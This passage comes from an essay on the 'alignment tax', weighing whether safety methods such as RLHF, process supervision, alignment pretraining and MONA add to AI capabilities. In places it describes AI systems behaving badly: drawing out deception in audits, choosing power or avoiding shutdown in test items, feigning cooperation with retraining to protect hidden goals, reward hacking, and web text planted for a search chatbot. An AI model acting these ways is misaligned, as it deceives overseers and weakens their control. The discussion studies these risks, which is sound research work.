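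Critch wrote that robustness would never be neglected for long, because technology companies need it before they can release products. Advertisers had likewise paid for preference learning for years. He rated interpretability as very helpful and expected it to attract much more attention by 2030, so he did not think that everything companies pay for is useless for safety. The scores are one researcher's judgments, and he wrote that he made them with almost no deference to other people's views.

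More recent events give some support to his prediction about funding. In the opinion article *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that the pressure to release better models has also given companies strong reasons to build alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour. A separate model then scores the results. Rinehart reports that misalignment on these tests fell considerably during 2025, and that Google and OpenAI made progress as well as Anthropic. He says xAI was an exception, so competition evidently does not lead every company to do the same amount of this work.

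Rinehart sees the trend as a reason to welcome competition, while Critch's reasoning would lead a safety researcher to work on other problems. Both could be right. If a company would have developed a method two years later, an outside researcher who finds it today gives the world two extra years of its use. That may be valuable, especially if dangerous systems arrive during those years, but it is much less than the full value of the method.

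The same reasoning implies that safety researchers can do only limited harm. If companies would soon have found a method themselves, a safety researcher who finds it first brings its capability gain forward by only a short time. A critic therefore cannot easily claim both that safety researchers contribute nothing by working on profitable methods and that this work greatly speeds up AI. The two claims are consistent only if early discovery helps capability research more than safety, which might happen if a new method attracts investment that leads to further discoveries.

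Critch proposed judging research instead by whether it would make it easier for society to demand something of AI companies. A company can dismiss a demand more easily if the necessary techniques are ten years of research away than if they are one year away. Researchers who develop a technique early show that the demand is reasonable. A method chosen this way could be useful even with a substantial alignment tax, because its existence might persuade a government to require every developer to use it. In the model, such work increases the loss that developers must accept, so it could make a strict cost test unnecessary.

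### Whether cheaper safety brings deployment forward

Even a method that leaves a model's abilities unchanged may lead a company to release the model sooner. Critch argued in 2020 that progress in alignment would hasten the release of powerful systems and leave society less time to agree on treaties about them. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he wrote that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines", meaning the time until very powerful AI arrives. When researchers find a better way to make an AI do what people want, companies almost immediately use it in their products and in their own developers' tools. Interpretability helps developers understand what they are building, so they can build it faster. A truthful model can answer questions from someone trying to build an unsafe one. Critch concluded that researchers must think about who will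 use their results, because no technical advance is safe in itself, but he did not argue against any of these fields.

Christiano had questioned the earlier version of this argument in the comments on Critch's 2020 essay. He thought Critch was assuming that companies release a system as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability. Under that rule, better research changes when companies release a system but not how reliable it is at release. Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for example by releasing a system when its reliability and speed add up to some total.

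A hypothetical system scores 50 for reliability and 50 for speed, and each score rises by 10 a year. Then a discovery adds 10 points to its reliability.

| Release rule | Without the discovery | With the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 60 | Released after 1 year (reliability 60, speed 60) | Released at once (reliability 60, speed 50) |
| The scores add up to 120 | Released after 1 year (reliability 60, speed 60) | Released after 6 months (reliability 65, speed 55) |

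Under Critch's rule, the company uses the whole benefit of the discovery to release earlier. Under Christiano's, it releases six months earlier but keeps half of the gain in reliability. Critch confirmed that he was assuming more or less the first rule, since he considered reliability so dominant that it could be treated as the only factor. Neither offered data on how companies decide. Critch added that he thought robustness research had little direct value for humanity's long-term survival, but he did not think people should be afraid of it.

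They also disagreed about what society would have needed the lost time for. Christiano said alignment research helps directly, because competent AI is less likely to do things nobody wants if developers can better control what it is trying to do. Critch thought the largest share of the risk came from other sources, such as competition and political instability in a society full of AI systems that each serve their own users well. If Critch is right, alignment research uses up time that society needs for problems alignment does not solve. But better control may justify an earlier release if most of the danger comes from systems nobody can control.

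Krueger described a related problem he called the "ditch of danger". A badly aligned system is of little use, so nobody has much reason to deploy it. As its alignment improves, it becomes useful and tempting to deploy, although it still makes mistakes and nobody knows how it works. Krueger imagined a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars but had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of roughly 8,000 lives, almost all of them people with no share in the profit. In this account, a safety advance may increase the danger if it takes systems into the ditch and reduce it if it takes them out on the other side. A cost test can't distinguish the two, because both make the system more attractive to deploy.

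Hendrycks and Mazeika considered a version of this objection, that safety work might create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy models earlier. They replied that this was a future problem, because many companies in 2022 had no credible safety efforts. That reply is weaker if, as Rinehart says, the leading companies now treat alignment as part of product development.

Not everyone agrees that delay is good. One common argument is that a pause in AI development would let computing hardware accumulate, making progress sudden and hard to manage when work resumed. Krueger thought this effect would be small compared with the jump in speed when developers stop waiting for human decisions. An organisation may take weeks to discuss results that an AI could act on in milliseconds. If he is right, the most dangerous acceleration would come from removing people from the process, which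 a developer could do with or without a pause.

### Whether to avoid every capability gain

Supporters of the competitiveness requirement can answer that requiring that a method not harm performance is different from requiring that it improve performance. This is true of any single method, but in the selection model the average k of the survivors still rises to 0.64. That result depends on the assumption that k follows a bell curve. Many safety tools, such as a filter that checks a finished answer, might not change an AI model's abilities at all. If 60 of every 100 projects are tools with a k of zero and the other 40 follow the original curve, about 72 projects pass the strict test, and their average k is only 0.11. The critics' argument is much weaker in a field with many such tools than in one where most safety work changes how models learn.

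Even so, a k of zero on a performance test may leave out some costs. Krueger objects to the phrase "negative alignment tax" partly because it ignores the cost of assurance, meaning the work of finding out whether a system is safe. A training method might make a model more helpful and better behaved, yet its developer might still need weeks of human review to be confident that the improvement was real. Counting that review could make the method fail a test that it passes on the model's performance alone. If researchers leave assurance out of their estimates, the test will favour methods that improve a model's behaviour over methods that help people check it.

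Other replies accept that the requirement brings some capability gains and argue that the alternative is worse. The post *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* criticises people who avoid or conceal alignment work for fear of speeding up AI. One example is MIRI, which decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default. The post quotes someone involved who later thought the institute had been too cautious about sharing its work. It argues that nobody can work out how to build an aligned general intelligence without learning something about how to build a general intelligence. Promising alignment work will therefore have implications for capabilities, and researchers who avoid all work with such implications will also avoid the alignment work most likely to succeed.

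The author adds that withdrawal does little to slow AI progress, and cannot stop it, while most AI researchers are unconcerned. It also leaves fewer worried people inside the companies that build the most powerful systems. Those companies would then hire fewer alignment researchers, and the public would hear fewer warnings from people with standing in the field.

A rough calculation shows when this argument holds. Suppose capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers ten to one, and each safety researcher adds a tenth as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does. Safety research then speeds up capabilities by 1%. Giving up a third of safety progress to avoid this would hardly be worthwhile. But the calculation uses an average, and the critics worry about exceptions. A single safety method that made AI systems much more useful could outweigh the small effects of hundreds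 of others.

Hendrycks and Mazeika disagreed that safety research needs to advance capabilities, writing that many important, neglected and tractable safety problems don't require it and that general capabilities are obviously not neglected. Anomaly detection supports their view, since some methods improved it without making models much more accurate. But it is a fairly narrow problem, so it doesn't show that researchers could learn to control a general intelligence without making models much more capable.

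A commenter on the post about timelines preferred to decide case by case whether to share an idea. The commenter agreed that researchers make faster progress when they share information freely, but thought some ideas are better kept private for a while. If anyone who builds advanced AI will have to discover an idea, someone else will eventually publish it, and a safety researcher can keep thinking about it privately until then. The commenter found these decisions stressful and never knew whether they were right, but still considered them far better than a blanket policy. The post's author replied that safety and timelines are not equal concerns to trade against each other, and that most people would do more good by asking only how to reduce the risk.

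Capable models might also justify the risk of building them by doing safety research. Leike assumed they could when he argued for tolerating a high alignment tax in research assistants. Petri is an early example, although it audits models and does not devise new ways to align them. Leike, by then head of alignment at Anthropic, said Petri gave the company its first alignment measure to improve against, though not a perfect one. Lower scores are encouraging, but they partly reflect the company's efforts to lower them, so they may overstate how much safer the models are in general. Rinehart himself warns that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

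This is a good reason to use capable models for safety research, but a weaker one for safety researchers to make models more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested leaving that to the rest of the field and using the results once they exist. People who work on capabilities can also use AI assistance. Suppose the necessary safety research would take 12 years and a dangerous system is 10 years away. If AI makes both kinds of research 20% faster, the safety research takes 10 years and the dangerous system arrives in 8.3, so the safety research is still late. If AI makes safety research 50% faster and capability research only 20% faster, the safety research is ready after 8 years, shortly before the dangerous system arrives. But in both cases, the governments that Critch hoped would negotiate treaties have about 20 months less to do so.

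## What three safety methods did to performance

The effects of particular safety methods on models are one check on whether the competitiveness requirement favours capability gains. RLHF made language models so much more useful that all the major developers adopted it. Rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improved its mathematics, but the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a strong reasoning model without doing this. Alignment pretraining, which adds documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's training text, greatly changed how a small model answered questions about safety and slightly lowered its scores on ordinary tests.

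### An early measurement of the tax

Before they published results on RLHF, researchers at the AI company Anthropic measured the alignment tax of something much simpler. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, placed a prompt of about 4,600 words in front of each request. It contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Since a long prompt wastes computation and takes up space that the user might need, they also tried context distillation, which trains a copy of the model to behave without the prompt as the original behaves with it. If C is the prompt and X is any other text, training minimises

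KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) )

Here p₀(X | C) is the probability the original model assigns to the text X given the prompt C, and p(X) is the probability the copy assigns to X without the prompt. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they match.

Askell and colleagues tested models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made the smaller models worse, apparently by confusing them, but improved the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt and its distilled version both slightly lowered scores at every model size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than either method did. The prompt also made the models produce less toxic text. They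 warned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

### What RLHF did to GPT-3

Safety researchers wanted RLHF because people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot specify. For example, nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but someone who reads two answers can usually say which is better.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps. First, GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned from rankings for about 33,000 prompts to predict which answers they would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the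 reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They also preferred an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' purposes, aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. Results like this worry critics because a safety method improved the product more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

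However, training had not made the small model more knowledgeable than GPT-3. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, so it often continued a request instead of following it. Given a request in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced several more requests for stories, while the large InstructGPT wrote the story. Much of the improvement probably came from better use of abilities the model already had, but it was still a gain in general capabilities, since following instructions is one of them.

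Some scores fell. After PPO training, the model did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues tried two remedies, which correspond to two terms in the quantity that training maximises:

reward − β × (distance from the starting model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text)

A larger β keeps the model closer to how it behaved before PPO, but raising β reduced the reward (the reward model's score) considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD. A larger γ gives more weight to training on the kind of text GPT-3 first learned from. Adding this training reduced the drops in score on every test and had little effect on the contractors' preferences. The model then did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

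Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid a tax because it would encourage people to use unaligned models that did better on these tasks, and they warned that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption". The competitiveness requirement thus influenced their work directly, but on these tests it led them to limit a loss more than to seek a gain, since their remedy mostly recovered abilities that the safety training had removed. The large gain was on the customers' own prompts. Classification and question answering, which benchmarks often test, made up only about 18% of what customers did with the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks would therefore see the tax and miss the large benefit to customers.

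The extra training took little computation. For the largest model, the imitation step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computation) and the PPO step took 60. Together they added about 1.8% to the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. *Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such figures leave out the cost of collecting human judgements. This omission helps explain why Leike's rough guess for the whole development tax was higher, at 5–20%.

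The safety gains were less consistent than the gain in usefulness. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but had no such advantage without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3 did. It was no less biased than GPT-3, and in most cases it followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. RLHF had made the model more obedient, which helps safety only when the user means well.

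### Larger models and harmlessness

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) also trained models to avoid harm. Some of their workers asked a model for help and chose the better of two answers. Others tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful answer. The researchers trained a reward model on both sets of judgements.

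RLHF made the smaller models perform worse, and Bai and colleagues called these losses severe "alignment taxes". The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on average across seven standard tests when given no worked examples, and did about as well as before when given a few. This suggests that RLHF mainly taught them to recognize what a question required, which worked examples can also do. RLHF on ordinary conversation even improved the programming ability of models already trained on code. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to deploy a large model without alignment training.

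They also warned that people who studied only small models could draw the wrong conclusion. If a method lowers performance in small models but not in large ones, safety researchers who accept the competitiveness requirement have to train large models to find out whether the method meets it. Testing a safety method may then require the kind of work that makes AI more capable, even if the method itself does not.

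The benefits were uneven across the two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained on only one goal did much worse than chance at recognising answers that met the other. Language models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. Larger reward models handled both goals together better, but the goals still conflicted.

Later work showed that the tax also depends on what the reward model measures. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) trained models with hand-designed rewards, then tested them on a collection of unfamiliar language tasks. The tax was smaller when the reward accounted for an answer's relevance and applied different standards to different types of question. Removing either feature increased the tax.

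Researchers have since simplified the method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or new answers from the language model during training. *Large Language Models* cites a comparison, judged by GPT-4, in which DPO had a win rate of about 61% and PPO had a win rate of 57%.

### Whether RLHF sped up AI

The experiments measured what RLHF did to particular models, but judging whether research on it did harm also requires knowing what would have happened without that research. Christiano (2023), who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended doing so in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, to judge a model's actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. Before 2017, most machine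 learning researchers he spoke to considered this impractical because human judgements are expensive, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems, such as a model that misleads the people who judge it. He wanted to get the basic method working so researchers could study those problems in real systems and build more ambitious methods on it.

Christiano did not think that RLHF mattered much to AI companies' profits at the time. He argued that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, that companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it became important, and that safety researchers were a small share of the field and were not trying to speed it up. He added that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate what AI could do, and that progress would be more abrupt when they found out. In a later footnote, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early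 language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had come out two months earlier. He guessed that ChatGPT had added the equivalent of $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3. He thought people were impressed mainly because ChatGPT was easy to use, could hold a conversation, and showed them progress they had overlooked. He thought a model trained to imitate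 good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

The two disagreed less once they compared figures. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano probably accepted. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought ChatGPT had sped it up by closer to 8–16 weeks, because the new money would go more directly toward general AI and because more companies had started competing. If RLHF was responsible for half of that, its share would be four to eight weeks. These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, while Christiano's estimate of a few days is for his own earlier research, so they conflict less than they seem to.

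Neither man could observe a world without RLHF, and the available comparisons were poor substitutes. OpenAI had released two similar models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and only the second used PPO with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. But the two models may also have been trained on different data, and text-davinci-002 had been trained to imitate answers that people rated highly, which some commenters considered a form of reinforcement learning.

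A few weeks later, Habryka pointed to Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft had built into its search engine Bing. Another commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF. Working from that guess, Habryka argued that Sydney's bad behaviour made it commercially unviable, and that the difference between Sydney and ChatGPT showed how much RLHF mattered. Others replied that Microsoft might simply have trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, for example, which earlier models without RLHF did not do. It could also search the web, so users could plant text for it to find. One commenter suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but has a larger effect on how often it gives bad ones. If so, average scores on ordinary tests will underestimate RLHF's commercial value, because a company may refuse to release a model that occasionally does something outrageous.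 The part of RLHF that prevents bad behaviour would then also have hastened deployment.

It is just as hard to know who else would have developed RLHF. Habryka noted that no capabilities-focused company had built its own version except Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka thought Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Credit is also hard to assign when more than one contribution was necessary. One commenter gave the example of two founders who could not have started a company without each other. Each can claim all of the company's impact, so their claims add up to twice what it achieved.

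Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that Christiano's work had either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or done harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that developing something sooner can matter even if it is inevitable, and that any harm still has to be weighed against the benefits. But he acknowledged a good argument that the benefits of an early start were small. He had expected more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start giving interesting results on a fairly small version of GPT-3, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Most of the research that was supposed to follow RLHF therefore had to wait for larger models, and safety researchers could have spent those years on something else. He thought a stronger argument for harm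 was that people motivated by safety had helped train language models at all.

### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

RLHF usually bases rewards on the finished answer, so a model may get a reward for a correct answer it reached by faulty or deceptive reasoning. Some safety researchers therefore preferred process supervision, in which people judge each step. This encourages reasoning that people can follow and approve of, and gives the model less incentive to find methods that merely produce good-looking results.

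*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested process supervision on competition mathematics at OpenAI. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 gets about 0.41, which is lower than the 0.51 for a solution with three steps at 0.8, because it has one weak step. The paper compared this model with another trained only on whether final answers were correct.

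For each test problem, a language model wrote up to 1,860 solutions and a reward model chose one. The step-level reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers. Choosing the most common answer instead was correct for 69.6%. On 224 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the three methods scored 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3% respectively. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but a smaller experiment that removed this difference also favoured process supervision.

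Lightman and colleagues called this a negative alignment tax and hoped it would lead more developers to adopt process supervision. They showed that process supervision improved performance, at least in mathematics, but only argued that it improved safety. They did not test for deception or harmful behaviour, and they used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

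Step-level reward models turned out to be harder to use for training. In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason mainly by reinforcement learning. For mathematics and programming, simple rules checked whether the final answer was right or the code passed its tests. An early version trained with only such rules improved its accuracy on a demanding mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek reported that it had also tried step-level reward models, without success. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define, and checking them was difficult because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels were too expensive at a large scale. The language model also learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model to prevent this took more computation. DeepSeek still found such models useful for choosing among finished answers,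 as Lightman and colleagues had, but not useful enough to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

Rewards from automatic checks have since become standard, and *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) lists them among the methods now common at leading AI companies. But some training still rewards the reasoning itself. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek trained a model to grade whole mathematical proofs and used the grades as rewards. The quality of the reasoning was part of this task, since a correct final answer does not show that a proof is sound.

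DeepSeek based both decisions on performance. The safety argument for process supervision was as good in 2025 as in 2023, but the alternative had improved. A developer that uses a safety method for its performance has no reason to keep it when something else performs better. A method that slightly reduces performance, but is adopted because a company or regulator cares about safety, might last longer.

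### Alignment pretraining

Process supervision and RLHF both change a model after pretraining, when it has already learned from an enormous amount of text, including science fiction about murderous computers and technical papers about AI systems that deceive their developers. Tice and colleagues suspected that a model trained on many such accounts may come to expect AI assistants to behave badly, and then behave badly itself when told it is an AI assistant.

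To test this, they trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text and a second from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total and included news articles, research papers and stories. One version's documents described AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems that behaved well and explained why they had rejected the alternative.

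The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions, one of which would help an AI to gain power, avoid shutdown or protect its own goals. For example, a model designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers kept the other 1,503 separate, to see whether the effect would carry over to situations that the documents had not described. Before any further training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

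| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of well-behaved AI worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The difference remained after the usual later training with imitation and DPO. When the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

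The method slightly lowered scores on seven ordinary tests. The table gives the average and four of the tests, measured after the later training.

| When the documents about well-behaved AI were added | Average | General knowledge (MMLU) | Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Everyday physics (PIQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
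| Throughout | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| In the last tenth of training | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Only at the very end | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax and say the method fits into developers' existing training. Adding the documents late gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model without starting again. But some losses were larger than the average. PIQA offers two choices, so guessing would score about 0.50, and a fall from 0.66 to 0.55 removes more than two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip, and the researchers didn't have the resources to repeat the runs to find out how much of the difference was due to chance.

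Within these limits, the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that every safety method that sacrifices little performance also adds capability. Behaviour on the safety questions improved by more than 30 percentage points, while general capabilities stayed about the same or fell. The result resembles Hendrycks and Mazeika's Model B, which is safer than the original but no more capable. Whether alignment pretraining meets a competitiveness requirement depends on how strict the requirement is. It would fail if no loss of performance were allowed, but pass if a loss of five points were allowed.

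The method's safety benefit is less certain. A model that picks the better of two written options may still behave badly during a long task with real tools, and this model was too weak for such tasks. It may have partly learned how a well-behaved AI is supposed to answer. The method also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful examples starts to misbehave more generally. Tice and colleagues did not test the kinds of reasoning-focused training that leading companies now use, and such training might weaken the effect.

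### The case for a negative alignment tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, argues that researchers should actively look for safety methods that make AI more capable. It assumes that commercial pressure will keep producing more powerful AI whatever safety researchers do. Its best case is a method that eliminates the risk of catastrophe and improves performance so much that every developer has to use it. The post warns against passing off capability gains as safety work and against advancing capabilities before such methods exist.

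The post also reports a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers who had received grants. About 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. Respondents overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capabilities work.

This is good evidence that few alignment researchers want a complete ban on work with capability side effects. It is weak evidence about the competitiveness requirement, because a critic of the requirement could disagree with both statements too. Such a critic may accept that a useful safety project will sometimes advance capabilities and still think researchers choose too many such projects. The respondents had also attracted funding for their work, so if funders already preferred methods that improve performance,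 the survey would tend to include researchers who agreed with them.

RLHF is the post's main example, since companies with little interest in catastrophic risk adopted it for its effect on performance. One commenter objected that RLHF combines training for helpfulness with training for harmlessness, and thought the model would probably become even more capable if raters ignored harm and rewarded only helpfulness. The conflict that Bai and colleagues measured between the two goals makes this plausible. Suppose a raw model scores 50 for usefulness, a model trained only to be helpful scores 70, and one trained to be both helpful and harmless scores 66. The last model scores 16 points more than the raw model but 4 fewer than the best model the developer could have built. Christiano's standard of competitiveness requires the comparison with the best model, whereas the post compares GPT-4 with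 its raw version. The post replies that RLHF improved models in far more ways than refusals could have made them worse, which is true but does not show that the harmlessness training had a negative tax.

The post's strongest recent evidence was o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had just released. The post attributed o1's better reasoning, and a fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to harmful requests, to process supervision, which rewards each step of reasoning. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents that it used such rewards. A few months later, DeepSeek trained a strong reasoning model, R1, without them, so o1's success is weak evidence for process supervision.

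One commenter objected that spending money on alignment is still a tax, even if it improves performance, when the company knows a cheaper way to gain the same capability. Suppose $10 million spent on a safety method raises performance by 5 points, and the same sum spent on a larger model raises it by 8. Choosing the safety method then sacrifices 3 points. By this measure, RLHF probably had a negative tax in 2022, at least for OpenAI's customers, because it helped them more than a much larger model would have. Process supervision had a positive tax in DeepSeek's training, although it could still improve the choice among finished answers.

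Even a method that passes this stricter test may not make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. A commenter distinguished the average effect of alignment work on usefulness from the difference in difficulty between building the nearest safe form of very powerful AI and building the nearest dangerous one. A method that makes today's products more useful might bring both systems closer and still leave the dangerous one first. The post accepts this distinction and says that it favours only techniques that improve safety and capability together. RLHF improves both in current models, but whether it also brings safe and powerful AI closer depends on the more advanced methods that Christiano hoped to build on it.

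A commenter in the same discussion proposed an early version of alignment pretraining, in which models would train on large collections of invented text that showed good values and powerful AI systems obeying people. The commenter thought this might have a negative tax, or at least a smaller one than most alignment plans. Tice and colleagues' version had a small positive tax. Companies don't need it to keep up with their rivals, so its adoption depends on whether developers will accept scores a few points lower on ordinary tests for a model that behaves better.

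## Slower designs that the requirement would reject

The critics' second claim is about designs that would give up much more than a few points on ordinary tests, because they do without something leading developers rely on. Christiano's standard excludes nearly all of them, since his own example of an uncompetitive proposal was one that forbids some technique X. Three such designs have attracted serious research or money. One forbids training an AI on the later results of its actions. Another forbids building an agent, meaning a system that pursues goals by acting in the world. The third forbids any action without a mathematical proof that it is safe enough.

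Christiano thought that treating superhuman performance as inherently unsafe would leave a great deal of value unused. He also argued that nobody can tell in advance how much value a ban would give up, and later events support this. In a 2019 discussion of *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, one participant called reinforcement learning a huge fad with few commercial uses. Anyone who believed this would have expected to give up very little by banning it. About five years later, DeepSeek relied on reinforcement learning to train R1.

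### Kokotajlo's dilemma

Kokotajlo posed a dilemma for anyone who hopes to align AI built with existing methods. He conjectured that the most capable AI will combine the best algorithms, training objectives, and data or environments, and that a system lacking any of these will fall far behind. If he is right, people who design safety schemes have two options, and he thought both were bad.

Suppose the best route to general intelligence is to evolve large neural networks in a varied collection of video games, and the safety scheme requires an AI that wins debates in front of human judges. The developer could train a system on debates from the start. This avoids any goals the system might pick up from the games, but the system would be much worse at finding the truth than one that had learned from them. Alternatively, the developer could train a system on the games first and then retrain it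 to debate. By then the system may have goals of its own, and it may cooperate with the retraining only to protect them. Kokotajlo concluded that a competitive scheme would have to create a misaligned system deliberately and then try to fix it. He granted that a slower scheme could still be useful if campaigners stopped people from building the faster systems, but he expected stopping them to be hard too.

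A commenter suggested a third option, training both abilities together. At every stage the developer would have an agent and a question-answerer that knows everything the agent knows, and each training step would improve both. Whether this is competitive depends on whether a model that plays a game and answers questions about it has to be much larger than one that only plays, and whether finding such a model takes much more training. People can measure both. The commenter thought the answers were probably favourable, since the model would only have to report what it had already learned.

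Rohin Shah agreed that joint training made the dilemma much weaker. Kokotajlo was more doubtful, because he did not think tasks from an unrelated field could be mixed into the training of AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Shah replied that the questions would be about StarCraft itself, such as how to counter a particular strategy, and that training on related tasks often improves performance. He guessed that even unrelated tasks would slow training by less than a factor of ten. Another commenter pointed out that designing a scheme that aligns the system and stays competitive may be as hard as the whole alignment problem.

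Developers have mostly taken the second option, as OpenAI did when it used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. This took little compute, but it doesn't test Kokotajlo's fear, which was about systems capable enough to deceive the people retraining them. He later softened his claim, accepting that a system trained only to predict text might not be an agent and would then have no goals to protect. Alignment pretraining is somewhat like the third option when the main training includes documents about well-behaved AI from the start. In Tice and colleagues' small model, this had a slightly higher alignment tax than adding the documents late.

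### Rewarding foresight instead of results

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a ban of the kind Christiano described. They forbade training an agent on the later results of its actions. Their concern was reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. They were especially worried about hacks spread over several steps, because each step can look harmless and an early one can corrupt the evaluation of a later one.

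Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards that follow, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, favours the action that maximises

r₁ + A

A is the overseer's estimate, made before anyone sees the results, of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

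In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Some made-up scores show why the two methods lead to different behaviour.

| Tests the model writes | Overseer's score for the tests | Later score for the program | Total |
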